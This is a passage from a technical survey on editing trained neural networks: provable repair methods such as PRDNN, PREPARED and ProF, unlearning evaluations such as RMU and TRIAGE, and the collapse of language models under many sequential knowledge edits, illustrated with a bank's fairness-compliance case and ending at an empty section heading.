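The same design extends to regions of inputs. Between the points where a neuron switches, the output of this kind of network is a straight line, and a straight line stays within two limits if both its ends do. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The only switching point in that range is 1, so checking x at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 covers every input in the range. The answer is a = −0.2, with no other change, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

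The requirement can also be correct classification, since "the right class has the highest score" is a set of linear conditions. The largest network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. Before the edit, it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. After PRDNN's edit, it classified all 752 correctly but lost 5.3 points of accuracy on the ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 but lost 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The best edit took eight and a half minutes, although trying all ten layers to find it took about four hours.

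An edit guaranteed to work on some inputs can do worse on others than fine-tuning, which carries no guarantee. Sotoudeh and Thakur used their method, PRDNN, to repair a digit classifier with 88,010 weights on 100 lines of inputs, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. Accuracy on other foggy images rose by 43 to 46 percentage points, and accuracy on clear images fell by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with good settings took under two seconds, raised accuracy on the other foggy images by 60 points, and lowered it on clear images by 3.2 points. With other settings, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear images by more than 30 points.

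The aircraft network has 13,350 weights and five inputs, and advises a pilot which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its safety rule applies to a five-dimensional region, but the software that locates switching points could handle only two dimensions at a time on a network of this size. PRDNN therefore enforced the rule only on ten flat slices of the region, which took 21 seconds. Outside the slices, the edit still fixed 95% of 5,466 other violations and introduced no errors at 5,466 points that had been correct. Fine-tuning introduced errors at 650 of those points.

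### Ordinary networks and wider regions

PRDNN's two-copy network is no longer an ordinary one, so the bank would have to change the software that runs it as well as the weights. APRNN, from Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removes this drawback. It adds conditions to the linear program that control which neurons are on at each repair point. In the small example, the second neuron must stay off at x = 0.5:

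0.5(1 + b) − 1 + c ≤ 0

If only the same three numbers can change, the smallest edit becomes a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9, but the edit works in the original network.

To handle a region, APRNN needs a list of the region's corners. The list is short for a line segment, which has two, but a box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image can vary a little, the resulting box has about 10²³⁶ corners.

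*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method that avoids listing corners by working with ranges. It starts with an approach similar to interval bound propagation, a standard technique for checking networks that passes the lowest and highest possible values through each layer instead of a single number. This is harder when editing because the weights are still unknown. Suppose an input lies between 2 and 3 and has an unknown weight w. The product is at most 3w if w is positive and at most 2w if w is negative. PREPARED introduces an upper bound v and requires v ≥ 2w and v ≥ 3w. Both conditions are linear, and together they make v a valid upper bound whatever the sign of w.

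In later layers, the incoming range depends on the edit, so an unknown weight would multiply an unknown range. PREPARED avoids this by keeping those weights fixed and changing only the constants. This makes the whole problem one linear program, and any solution provably meets the requirement throughout the region. For large networks, PREPARED edits only the last few layers.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 cases from a 2022 competition for network-checking software, each consisting of a network and a property it violated. PREPARED repaired all 423, each within 45 seconds. Other methods, which edited the network and ran a checker until it confirmed the property, repaired at most 185 within ten minutes. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results show only that the edited networks satisfied the properties. When PREPARED had to satisfy all of a network's properties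 at once, it succeeded in 62 of 66 cases.

Accuracy figures come from a second experiment, on two image classifiers. The task was to classify 50 foggy images correctly, along with every image that differed from one of them by a tiny amount in each pixel. PREPARED met the condition for all 50 in both networks:

| | 17.2 million weights | 51.9 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change per pixel | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
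| Accuracy before → after | 79.2% → 75.3% | 28.9% → 28.2% |
| Test images with a provably stable, correct answer | 75.8% → 71.5% | 20.5% → 16.8% |
| Time | 88 seconds | 11 minutes |

The third row shows that the edit gained guarantees on 50 images but lost provable stability on about 4% of all test images, a loss that ordinary accuracy does not measure. The regions are also very small. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a region of half a step around an image contains no other image that such a file could store.

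Fine-tuning with a checker also met the condition for all 50 images on the smaller network, in as little as 15 seconds, but accuracy fell to about 57%. APRNN kept accuracy at 79.0% but met the condition for only five images. On BERT, a transformer used here to classify the sentiment of sentences, PREPARED raised the number of provably stable sentences in the editing set from 60 to all 66. This took 16 minutes and reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 83.5%.

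### Conditions on gradients and on inner layers

Some requirements concern how an output responds to an input. For example, a rule that predicted risk must not rise with income is a condition on the gradient of predicted risk with respect to income. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad as the first efficient method for meeting such conditions. ProGrad uses the same idea as APRNN. When each neuron's on or off state is fixed, the gradient is a product of weight matrices, so it is linear in the edit if only one of those matrices can change.

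Integrated gradients explains a model's answer by scoring how much each word contributed to it. ProGrad edited two language models, with 1 and 1.7 billion weights, to make these scores match those of a larger model on sentences that the edited model had misclassified. With 100 sentences, the 1-billion-weight model met 25% of the word-level conditions before the edit and 100% afterwards, while fine-tuning reached 53%. Its accuracy on other sentences went from 60.6% to 60.7%, and that of the 1.7-billion-weight model rose from 85.9% to 88.2%. The edits took between 9 and 32 minutes.

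This guarantee covers only the listed sentences. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's explanations. For example, a bank might edit its network so that the postcode appears unimportant for the applicants an auditor will examine.

Provable repair methods for transformers have mostly edited the final layer. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, which guarantees the correct classification of listed images without changing the architecture. But when there are only two classes, the final layer has just two rows of weights, which leaves little room to satisfy many conditions. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the layer before it, which is a 768-by-768 matrix in BERT and the smaller DistilBERT.

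A function like σ follows this layer, so an edit's effect is not exactly linear. WARP approximates the effect with a straight line, solves for the smallest edit, recalculates the line at the new weights and repeats, usually four to six times. It stops only when a check on the actual network shows that every listed sentence has the right answer by a set margin. This check, rather than the approximation, provides the guarantee on those sentences.

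Hsu and colleagues repaired about 50 or 100 sentences at a time, which attackers had altered to fool the models. All of them ended up correct, but other text suffered:

| Model and task | Sentences repaired | Accuracy on other text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 | 98.2% → 91.4% | 33 s |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 | 98.5% → 92.7% | 77 s |
| DistilBERT, whether one sentence implies another | 47 | 99.2% → 83.8% | 9 s |
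| BERT, whether one sentence implies another | 50 | 99.0% → 86.2% | 15 s |

These drops in accuracy would have been much larger without a second list of 200 or 800 sentences whose answers had to stay the same. DistilBERT's accuracy on sentiment fell to 0.8% when that list was empty and was 95.8% when it held 2,400 sentences, though the repair then generalized less well to new attacks. WARP also needs up to 30 steps of fine-tuning beforehand to make the layer responsive enough to edit.

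WARP also guarantees a small safe region around each repaired sentence, measured in the edited layer's inputs. The proof is valid but of limited use against real attacks. For DistilBERT on sentiment analysis, the median attack in the test set was about 37 times as far from the nearest repaired sentence as the guaranteed region extends.

### A compliance case: decisions that ignore age or gender

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, the closest match to the bank's problem. ProF is designed for individual fairness, which requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Unlike equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, this condition applies to one person at a time, so a proof can cover a person and all of their counterparts.

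Their worked example has a sensitive attribute x₁, which can be anything from 0 to 8, and another feature x₂, which may differ by up to 1 between people who count as similar. The network computes

y = 1 − 0.1σ(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1σ(x₁ − 6x₂)

and approves anyone with y of at least 0. Someone with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 scores 0.2 and gets approval. A similar person with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1 scores −0.6 and does not.

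Interval bound propagation puts both sums between −6 and 14, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 14. This gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. The true minimum is −0.6, because no person's inputs can bring both neurons to 14 at once; one reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1, and the other only when x₂ = −1. An edit based on the lower bound would change the weights more than necessary, because it would correct for values of y that no person's inputs can produce.

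ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds, which limit each neuron by a formula in x₁ and x₂ and so keep track of what the neurons have in common. In the example, the smallest edit to the last layer that approves everyone similar depends on the bounds:

| Bounds | Lowest y before the edit | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.8 | 0.129 |
| Symbolic | −0.96 | 0.098 |
| Exact | −0.6 | 0.075 |

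ProF works in two phases. The first uses gradient descent, with 200 steps in the experiments, so ProF as a whole is not a single-step edit. This phase adjusts every layer except the last so that similar people produce similar inputs to the last layer. It reduces the width of the intervals plus the ordinary training loss on up to 500 examples, with the loss included to preserve accuracy. This makes unfair decisions rarer but does not guarantee that none remain.

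The second phase calculates the smallest change to the last layer that makes the result provable. For each person i in the repair set, let L be a lower bound on the output across everyone similar, and U an upper bound. The decision is consistent if L ≥ 0, so that all are approved, or U < 0, so that all are rejected. A linear program cannot express "or", so ProF gives each person a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and requires

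L ≥ −M(1 − z) and U < Mz

where M is a very large number. If z is 1, the first condition becomes L ≥ 0 and the second is always true. If z is 0, the second becomes U < 0 and the first is always true. A problem that mixes such yes-or-no variables with ordinary ones is a mixed-integer program.

One remaining obstacle is that the unknown change in the weights multiplies the unknown inputs to the layer, which makes the problem nonlinear. Ma and colleagues remove this product by using a standard result called duality to replace "the lowest output over the region" with a new set of variables. Every permitted choice of these variables gives a valid lower bound on the output, so the solver only has to find one choice whose bound is high enough.

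ProF was tested on small networks trained on four tabular datasets: Adult, Bank Marketing, German Credit, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Each repair set contained 100 people. Before the edit, an average of 9.2% of them had a similar counterpart who would get a different decision. After the edit, none did in any of the nine tests. GRFT, the best of the three earlier methods, left 2.8% with such a counterpart.

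The table gives the results for each full dataset, where the proof does not apply.

| Dataset and attribute | Decisions that change with the attribute: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 1.80% → 0% | 73.85% → 72.06% |
| COMPAS, race | 8.77% → 0% | 73.85% → 72.47% |
| COMPAS, age | 44.86% → 0.49% | 73.85% → 70.28% |
| Adult, gender | 2.74% → 0.79% | 85.24% → 82.50% |
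| Adult, race | 4.15% → 1.48% | 85.24% → 82.05% |
| Adult, age | 21.64% → 0.83% | 85.24% → 83.67% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.60% → 0% | 72.67% → 69.67% |
| German Credit, age | 2.90% → 0% | 72.67% → 69.67% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 1.12% → 0.29% | 89.53% → 89.35% |

Ma and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 95.93% for ProF and 71.44% for GRFT. (Their starting average of 10.56% is slightly higher than the average of the nine figures. Recalculating gives 95.7% and 70.0%, which does not affect the ranking.) ProF reduced average accuracy by 2.27 points to 76.86%, while GRFT reduced it by 3.32 points. Fine-tuning on copies of the data in which the sensitive attribute had been changed reduced it by only 1.81 points, but was much less effective. ProF took 18 seconds on average.

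The improvement varied more when software searched for unfair cases instead of sampling them. Across all the tests, four search tools found 84% to 95% fewer cases after the edit. But for race in the Adult data, one tool still found 74% as many as before.

In the German Credit dataset, 700 of the 1,000 loan applicants are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time and would never treat two similar people differently. Both edited networks had 69.67% accuracy and made no inconsistent decisions, even among 100,000 random inputs. This doesn't prove that they approve everyone, but a bank with such a result should check how many applicants its network still turns down. ProF's solver can always meet the requirement trivially by setting the last layer's weights to zero, which makes the network give every applicant the same answer. Only the solver's preference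 for small changes and the accuracy preserved by the first phase lead it to a different solution.

A simpler edit, which none of the three earlier methods uses, is to cut the age input out of the network, as for data minimisation. This guarantees that age alone never changes a decision for any applicant, and it needs no solver. ProF has an advantage over this edit when the definition of "similar" is wider. In one set of tests, people also counted as similar if their working hours differed by up to one hour a week, or if the credit they asked for fell within the same band of 100. ProF again made all the decisions in the repair set consistent and reduced inconsistent decisions across the full datasets by 92%.

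### How much is a narrow guarantee worth?

A proof covers only the condition as written. If a network meets ProF's condition for gender, the gap in its error rates between men and women can still be as wide as before, because other features correlate with gender. Many requirements are also hard to write down. Tao and Thakur give the safety of chatbots as an example, and no one has a set of linear conditions for "does not reveal hazardous knowledge".

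Size is the other main restriction. ProGrad has edited models with more than a billion weights, but only in their last layers and for at most 200 sentences. ProF's difficulty depends more on the size of the repair set than on the size of the network, because each person in the set adds a yes-or-no variable, which in the worst case doubles the work. ProF took seconds for a hundred people, but a bank with 100,000 customers could not assume it would work for all of them.

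Sometimes no edit to a given layer can meet the requirement. With all 752 difficult photographs, PRDNN found a repair in seven of SqueezeNet's ten layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that the other two could not be repaired. In the aircraft network, only the last layer could be repaired. Such a proof is useful because when fine-tuning fails, the user doesn't know whether other settings would have worked. But the proof rules out only edits to that one layer in the two-copy design. A failure by PREPARED is even weaker evidence, because its bounds are conservative and it may find no solution when a good edit exists.

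The argument for provable repair is that a test score guarantees even less. If an auditor tries 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 people in a million. That bound also holds only if future applicants resemble the sample, whereas a proof about a region of inputs covers every applicant in it, including any found by deliberately searching for an exception. Testing is weaker still for erasure, because no finite set of tests can certify that a record's influence is gone.

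This defence is convincing when the region covers every input the requirement applies to, as in the aircraft rule or a ban on using age, but weaker when the region is only a sample of those inputs. ProF's proof for the Adult data covers 100 people and their counterparts, and the evidence for the other 48,742 people is an ordinary test score.

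## What does an edit cost in behaviour that should stay the same?

Each weight affects a model's answers to many inputs, so even an edit that provably meets its requirement can change answers that should stay the same. An edit can damage related knowledge or general ability, or make the model's answers contradict each other, and the damage can build up over many edits. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models with 1 to 34 billion weights and concerns editing facts or unlearning rather than fairness.

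### How a change spreads

ROME's formula makes the spread easy to calculate. If the edit targets the input k, the layer's output for any other input x changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the change intended for k, and the fraction is the share of that change that x receives. If k is (1, 0) and C is the identity matrix, an input of (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change and (0, 1) receives none. A C based on ordinary text reduces the share for many common inputs, but no choice of C can protect an input that is almost identical to k.

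An edit made for one input will probably also affect other inputs that the network represents similarly, even if a person wouldn't call them similar. Two loan applicants with different jobs and debts can produce nearly the same activity in the last layer of a bank's network. If the bank edits that layer so that the network approves one of them, the network will probably approve the other too, even if that person is going to default.

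An edit has to change the output for some similar inputs, because a corrected fact must still hold when the prompt is reworded. It should leave the output for others unchanged, but the examples given to the formula are its only information about which inputs are which.

### Knowledge close to the target

CounterFact, a standard benchmark for editing, replaces true facts with false ones and then tests the model on the same kind of fact about similar subjects, where its answers should not change. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and added newer models, making 2,000 edits to each model, 100 at a time.

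| Model | New answer preferred after editing | Similar subjects correct: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 91.7% | 85.1% → 60.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 99.3% | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 99.8% | 83.4% → 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% |

The same method lowered one model's score by 25 points and another's by only 4, so a result on one model is a poor guide to the next. The edits mostly failed to take effect on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which probably distorts the shift calculated from the formula.

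Unlearning can damage related knowledge in less visible ways. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested what happens when a harmless question appears next to text from the forgotten subject. The methods they tested included RMU, which fine-tunes a few layers so that hazardous text produces random internal activity. They compared RMU with their own method, RA², on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights.

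| Accuracy | Original | RMU | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions (should fall to about 25%) | 63.7% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| MMLU, the broad exam | 58.1% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| MMLU, with a hazardous question placed before each question | 55.9% | 29.5% | 42.2% |

The third row shows that RMU leaves the model close to guessing on ordinary exam questions when hazardous material comes before them, although RMU looks almost perfect in the first two rows. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

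RA² also moves the model's internal activity on forgotten text, but towards the activity that nearby retained text produces, so the later layers can still use it. When Ling and colleagues reversed the direction, the model forgot just as much and kept its ordinary MMLU score, but its score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Much of RMU's damage therefore seems to come from where it moves the activity rather than from forgetting itself.

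### Telling a precise edit from a broken model

A low score on the forget set can mean that the edit was precise or that the model is ruined. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to distinguish these cases by measuring how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. For each weight, they square the gradient of the loss on each text and average the results. They calculate how much these sensitivities changed during unlearning on three sets of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia.

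Each unlearned model falls into one of four classes, depending on the size and location of the change. The examples come from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 after unlearning hazardous biology and computer security.

| Class | Rule, applied in this order | Example | Change: forget / adjacent / generic | Accuracy lost: forget / adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Every change is below 1.5% | RSV | 0.03% / 0.03% / 0.23% | None / none |
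| Globally destructive | Generic change is above 1% and at least 75% of the larger of the other two | SPUL | 5.2% / 5.5% / 21.9% | 55% / 59% |
| Partially localised | Forget set changes more than adjacent text | RMU | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | 48% / 28% |
| Collateral dominant | Adjacent text changes at least as much as the forget set | DPO | 7.6% / 17.8% / 0.2% | 9% / 7% |

Of the 12 methods tested on this model, three had almost no effect, four damaged the model generally, and four changed adjacent text at least as much as their target. The remaining method, RMU, was partially localised, but the model still lost 28% of its accuracy on adjacent exam subjects such as virology. All 12 methods rely on training rather than a closed-form edit, so these counts are weak evidence about methods like GROM, but the same measurement would work on them.

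The classes are less reliable than they look, because RMU's changes on the forget set and on adjacent text have overlapping margins of error, as do those of a close variant that was placed in the collateral class. The internal measure also fails to predict behaviour. Across the 12 methods, the gap in sensitivity between forget and adjacent text had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou accept this and recommend TRIAGE for picking out models that need more testing. It seems most useful for catching edits that did nothing or broke everything.

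### General ability and judgement

Researchers usually measure general ability with broad exams and language tasks. When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reading comprehension score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, none of which concerned refusals, the model also became much worse at telling dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

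However, an edited model can be damaged even when its exam score holds steady. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 factual edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, then asked it about unedited facts. Each question came with three conflicting documents, one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading.

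| Model | MMLU | Correct answers with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| After MEMIT | 60.50% | 45.4% |
| After cautious fine-tuning | 62.75% | 47.1% |

The edited models were worse at determining when to answer from a document rather than from their own weights. Anand checked whether this was general damage by adding random noise to the same layers. Noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 37% still reduced this ability less than MEMIT did. The test is harsher than normal use, where documents don't conflict on every question, but many companies run language models on retrieved documents and would care about this loss.

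### When the consequences don't follow

If an edit changes a model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", its answer to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" should change too. ROME and its successors attach the new fact to the internal activity that the subject's name, here "the UK", produces. A question that doesn't name the subject can produce quite different activity, so the edit may not change the answer to it, and the model then gives contradictory answers to the two questions.

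Portability is a model's ability to apply a changed fact to related questions. *SAKE* (2025) measured it in language models that take audio as input. After a series of edits, most editing methods scored below the random baseline on portability, even though answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same.

Text models can also fail on rephrased questions, which are an easier test. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a version of MEMIT made 1,000 edits to Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer to 98.8% of the original CounterFact prompts but only 54.4% of the rephrased ones. On ZsRE, a question-and-answer set, it did so for 94.8% of the original prompts and 89.1% of the rephrased ones, so the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of fact.

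A narrower edit does less harm to neighbouring facts but is more likely to make the model's answers contradict each other.

### How many edits can a model bear?

An operator who receives erasure requests or corrections every week will edit the same model repeatedly. In 2022, ROME's edits to GPT-J largely undid one another when it changed 10,000 facts in succession. Newer methods can make more edits before they fail, but how many depends on the model, the method and how many edits are calculated at once. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) documents MEMIT's failure in detail.

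| Method and model | Edits per calculation | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama 3 | 100 | Stable for about 1,000 edits, then rapid and almost total collapse by 2,000 | *Spectral Characterization* |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 100 | Stable to 3,000, steep decline around 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1 | Sharp decline after about 2,000 | Liu and colleagues |
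| Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3 (8 billion) | 1 | 91.3% of edits still work after 10,000 | Liu and colleagues |

Large batches help because the formula finds one compromise for all 100 facts in a batch. Making 2,000 edits one at a time produces 2,000 compromises, each of which disturbs the ones before it.

These figures are not safe limits for other models. With published settings and 1,000 edits, Anand found that AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5 to chance on MMLU, and MEMIT did the same to a Mistral model. (Anand estimated the inputs to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened the protection.)

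Projection is AlphaEdit's main idea, but it explains less of the method's ability to withstand many edits than one might expect. The directions it treats as empty are only nearly empty, so each edit slightly disturbs the retained knowledge. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that this disturbance grew steadily over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection.

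AlphaEdit's other safeguard, which seems to matter more, is to add the inputs of earlier edits to the list it protects. In Liu and colleagues' work on sequential editing, several methods, including AlphaEdit, lasted for thousands of edits with this record of past edits but typically degraded within a few hundred without it.

A layer with a single weight shows why. Suppose every edit has the input 1 and is meant to raise the output by 1, and the retained knowledge counts for as much as one edit. A method that ignores past edits adds 1/2 to the weight each time. One that protects past inputs adds 1/(t + 1) at edit number t. Solving for all t edits together, with each intended increase measured from the original weight, changes the weight by a total of t/(t + 1).

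| Number of edits | Ignore past edits | Protect past inputs | Solve for all edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.49 | 1.00 |

Real edits change the weights in many directions and partly cancel, so this is a worst case. Liu and colleagues prove the same three upper limits on how much the weights in real layers grow: proportional to the number of edits, proportional to its logarithm, or constant.

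Their batch-equivalent method reaches the third pattern while taking edits one at a time. After each edit, it updates a running summary of all the inputs so far and adjusts the weights to match what a single joint calculation would have produced, without storing the old edits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits on CounterFact, Qwen3's MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. However, the size of the weights in one edited layer still grew by a quarter, and the proof assumes that the edited layers don't affect one another, although they do in a real model.

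*HiEdit*, the reinforcement-learning editor, uses a different method and reports similar results over many edits. Most general scores were close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits, and performance was strong at 20,000.

The limits are much lower for edits that go beyond simple facts. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) made successive edits to teach models about changed programming interfaces. Before editing, the models solved every test task within five attempts. After editing with ROME, MEMIT or MALMEN, they solved none in most settings, and one model could only repeat the keyword "def". In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits for every method.

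### How tests hide the damage

An average over all applicants can hide heavy losses for a small group, and an average over different measures can be just as misleading. In the cultural study, the methods GRACE and WISE looked stable over many edits only because they left other answers unchanged, even as they became less successful at making the requested changes.

The retain set can also be too narrow. Many unlearning tests compare the forget set only with general text. In TRIAGE, DPO's change was 0.2% on general text but 17.8% on adjacent text, so a test on general text alone would make it look harmless. A narrow retain set can harm the edit as well as the test. Wang and colleagues found that their null-space method damaged retained knowledge when they set its ridge too low, and suggest that the edit was moving along directions the retain set did not cover.

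Some tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model part of the expected answer. If an edit should make a model answer "New South Wales", the test feeds in "New South" and checks whether the model continues with "Wales", which almost any model would do. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with having the model write the whole answer itself. Every editing method scored lower without the supplied text, and the weaker methods' scores fell most.

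CounterFact's usual success measure has a related flaw, because it checks only whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that had lost all its knowledge would pass about half the time. After 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored between 48% and 49%, which is about chance level rather than partial success. GPT-J then scored 97.8% at 10,000 edits, and they could not tell whether the model had recovered or the test had gone wrong.

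Anand's collapsed models, by contrast, kept 100% edit success and gave normal-looking answers about neighbouring facts, but their exam scores were at chance. Anyone making repeated edits should therefore regularly run a general exam and read some text the model generates, because the standard editing scores may not reveal a collapse.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

One view is that these losses are inherent wherever the inputs to change and the inputs to keep overlap. The two-weight example proves this for identical inputs, and the same conflict appears in milder forms. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that projection weakens an edit whenever the edited fact shares directions with existing knowledge. *EvoEdit* (2025) points out that AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits constrains each new one more tightly, so it becomes harder to learn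 a new fact without disturbing old ones. There is also a hard limit, since a matrix that takes n-dimensional inputs can produce arbitrary new outputs for at most n linearly independent inputs.

Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, work out the conflict for a single fact. Let r be the shift in the layer's output that would make the model state the new fact. Because a formula like MEMIT's also protects other knowledge, the new weights deliver only a fraction β of that shift:

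β = ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = kᵀ(C₀ + K_pK_pᵀ)⁻¹k

K_p holds the inputs of earlier edits. The value of ρ is small when protected inputs have large components along the directions in k, so overlap weakens the edit.

MetaKE then sets two requirements. The delivered part, βr, must be at least m, or the model won't state the fact. The undelivered part, (1 − β)r, must be at most τ, or the result will be too far from the plan. The size of r therefore has to satisfy

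m/β ≤ r ≤ τ/(1 − β)

When m = 1 and τ = 0.5, a ρ of 4 gives a β of 0.8, and any shift between 1.25 and 2.5 works. If ρ is 1, β is 0.5, and the shift would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible. But the second requirement is a modelling choice, and a larger τ would make more edits possible.

The same analysis also supports the opposing view, that much of the damage comes from defects in present methods. Among 500 ZsRE facts, ρ was about 49 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th, yet existing methods regularise the target shift equally strongly for every fact. MetaKE simulates each edit first and adjusts the target according to the result. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it gave the new answer to 98.0% of rephrased questions, compared with 86.2% for AlphaEdit, and kept slightly more neighbouring facts (78.8% against 77.2%). On these figures, AlphaEdit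 was not on the Pareto front, because MetaKE did better on both measures. However, the gain on neighbouring facts is too small to rely on, since Suresh and Hariharan measured AlphaEdit at 69.0% on them. An improved version of AlphaEdit had also already reached 97.6% on rephrased questions.

The evidence favours the second view for damage that builds up over many edits. The batch-equivalent method uses the same kind of layer and the same objective as MEMIT, yet it avoids most of the collapse, at least up to 10,000 facts.

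For knowledge close to the target, both views are partly right. On questions following hazardous text, RA² avoided about half of RMU's accuracy loss on Zephyr, but only about a fifth on Qwen3. A better method might avoid more, but no experiment so far shows that the rest is avoidable.

TRIAGE gives the clearest sign that an edit's side effects depend on the data as well as the method. On Llama 3.1, when the target was hazardous knowledge, the unlearning method NPO changed adjacent text twice as much as the target (12.2% against 6.1%). When the target was the Harry Potter novels, NPO changed the target by 13.3% and the text to keep by only 0.03%, even though that text came from a fan wiki about the same stories. Texts on the same subject evidently don't always share directions inside the network.

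The bank can check for this kind of overlap before editing. If the creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejects and the future defaulters it rightly rejects produce the same activity in the last layer, no edit to that layer can approve one group without the other. The bank would have to edit an earlier layer where their activity still differs or, if their application data are the same too, collect better data.

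## Why do such edits need access to the weights?

Before making the edit, the bank has to look at activity inside its network to check whether two groups of applicants overlap in the last layer. A bank that licenses its model from a vendor usually sees only the scores, so it can't run that check or make the edit.

### What an editor has to read and write

An editor may need the weights, the inputs to the edited layer, gradients, sample data, and permission to replace the copy of the model that people use. These are separate needs. GROM's formula for the edit P doesn't include the matrix W, and when Batorski and colleagues scramble a hazardous subject, the target D doesn't depend on W either. Someone who had only the layer's inputs could therefore calculate P. But those inputs exist only inside the running model, and someone still has to add P to W.

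Two other closed-form methods for language models have similar requirements. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) multiplies a layer's matrix by a correction it calculates from a few examples. *RePAIR* (2026) shifts the model's activity on unwanted prompts towards its activity when it refuses, so it also needs a set of refusal prompts.

| Method | Inputs to the edited layer | Gradients | Sample data |
|---|---|---|---|
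| GROM | Yes | No | Text to forget and text to keep |
| *ZeroUnlearn* | Yes | Not for the formula itself | A few examples to forget |
| *RePAIR* | Yes | No | Examples to forget, examples to keep, refusal prompts |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Yes | Yes, to find the new value | The facts to change and a sample of ordinary text |
| MEND | Yes | Yes | One corrected answer per edit, plus practice edits to train the editor |
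| Newton step for erasure | Only in the last-layer version | Yes, and the curvature of the loss | The record to delete and the remaining records |
| Task vector | No | Yes, to fine-tune a copy | Examples of the unwanted behaviour |
| Metanetwork | No | No | None for the edit, some to train the metanetwork |
| ProF | Bounds on them | Yes, in its first phase | Training examples and the people to repair |

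Every method also requires running the model and writing the new weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that even the metanetwork is useful to an auditor only if the auditor has access to the weights.

ROME and related methods need each fact split into a subject, a relation and an object, so they can't use a novel or a customer's file without converting it first. Batorski and colleagues left these methods out of the MUSE and WMDP comparisons for this reason. Most erasure methods also require the operator to keep the data it wants to erase until the edit is finished.

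Finally, the edited file has to replace the one in use. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, an edit to the bank's test copy changes nothing for applicants.

### What an outsider can change

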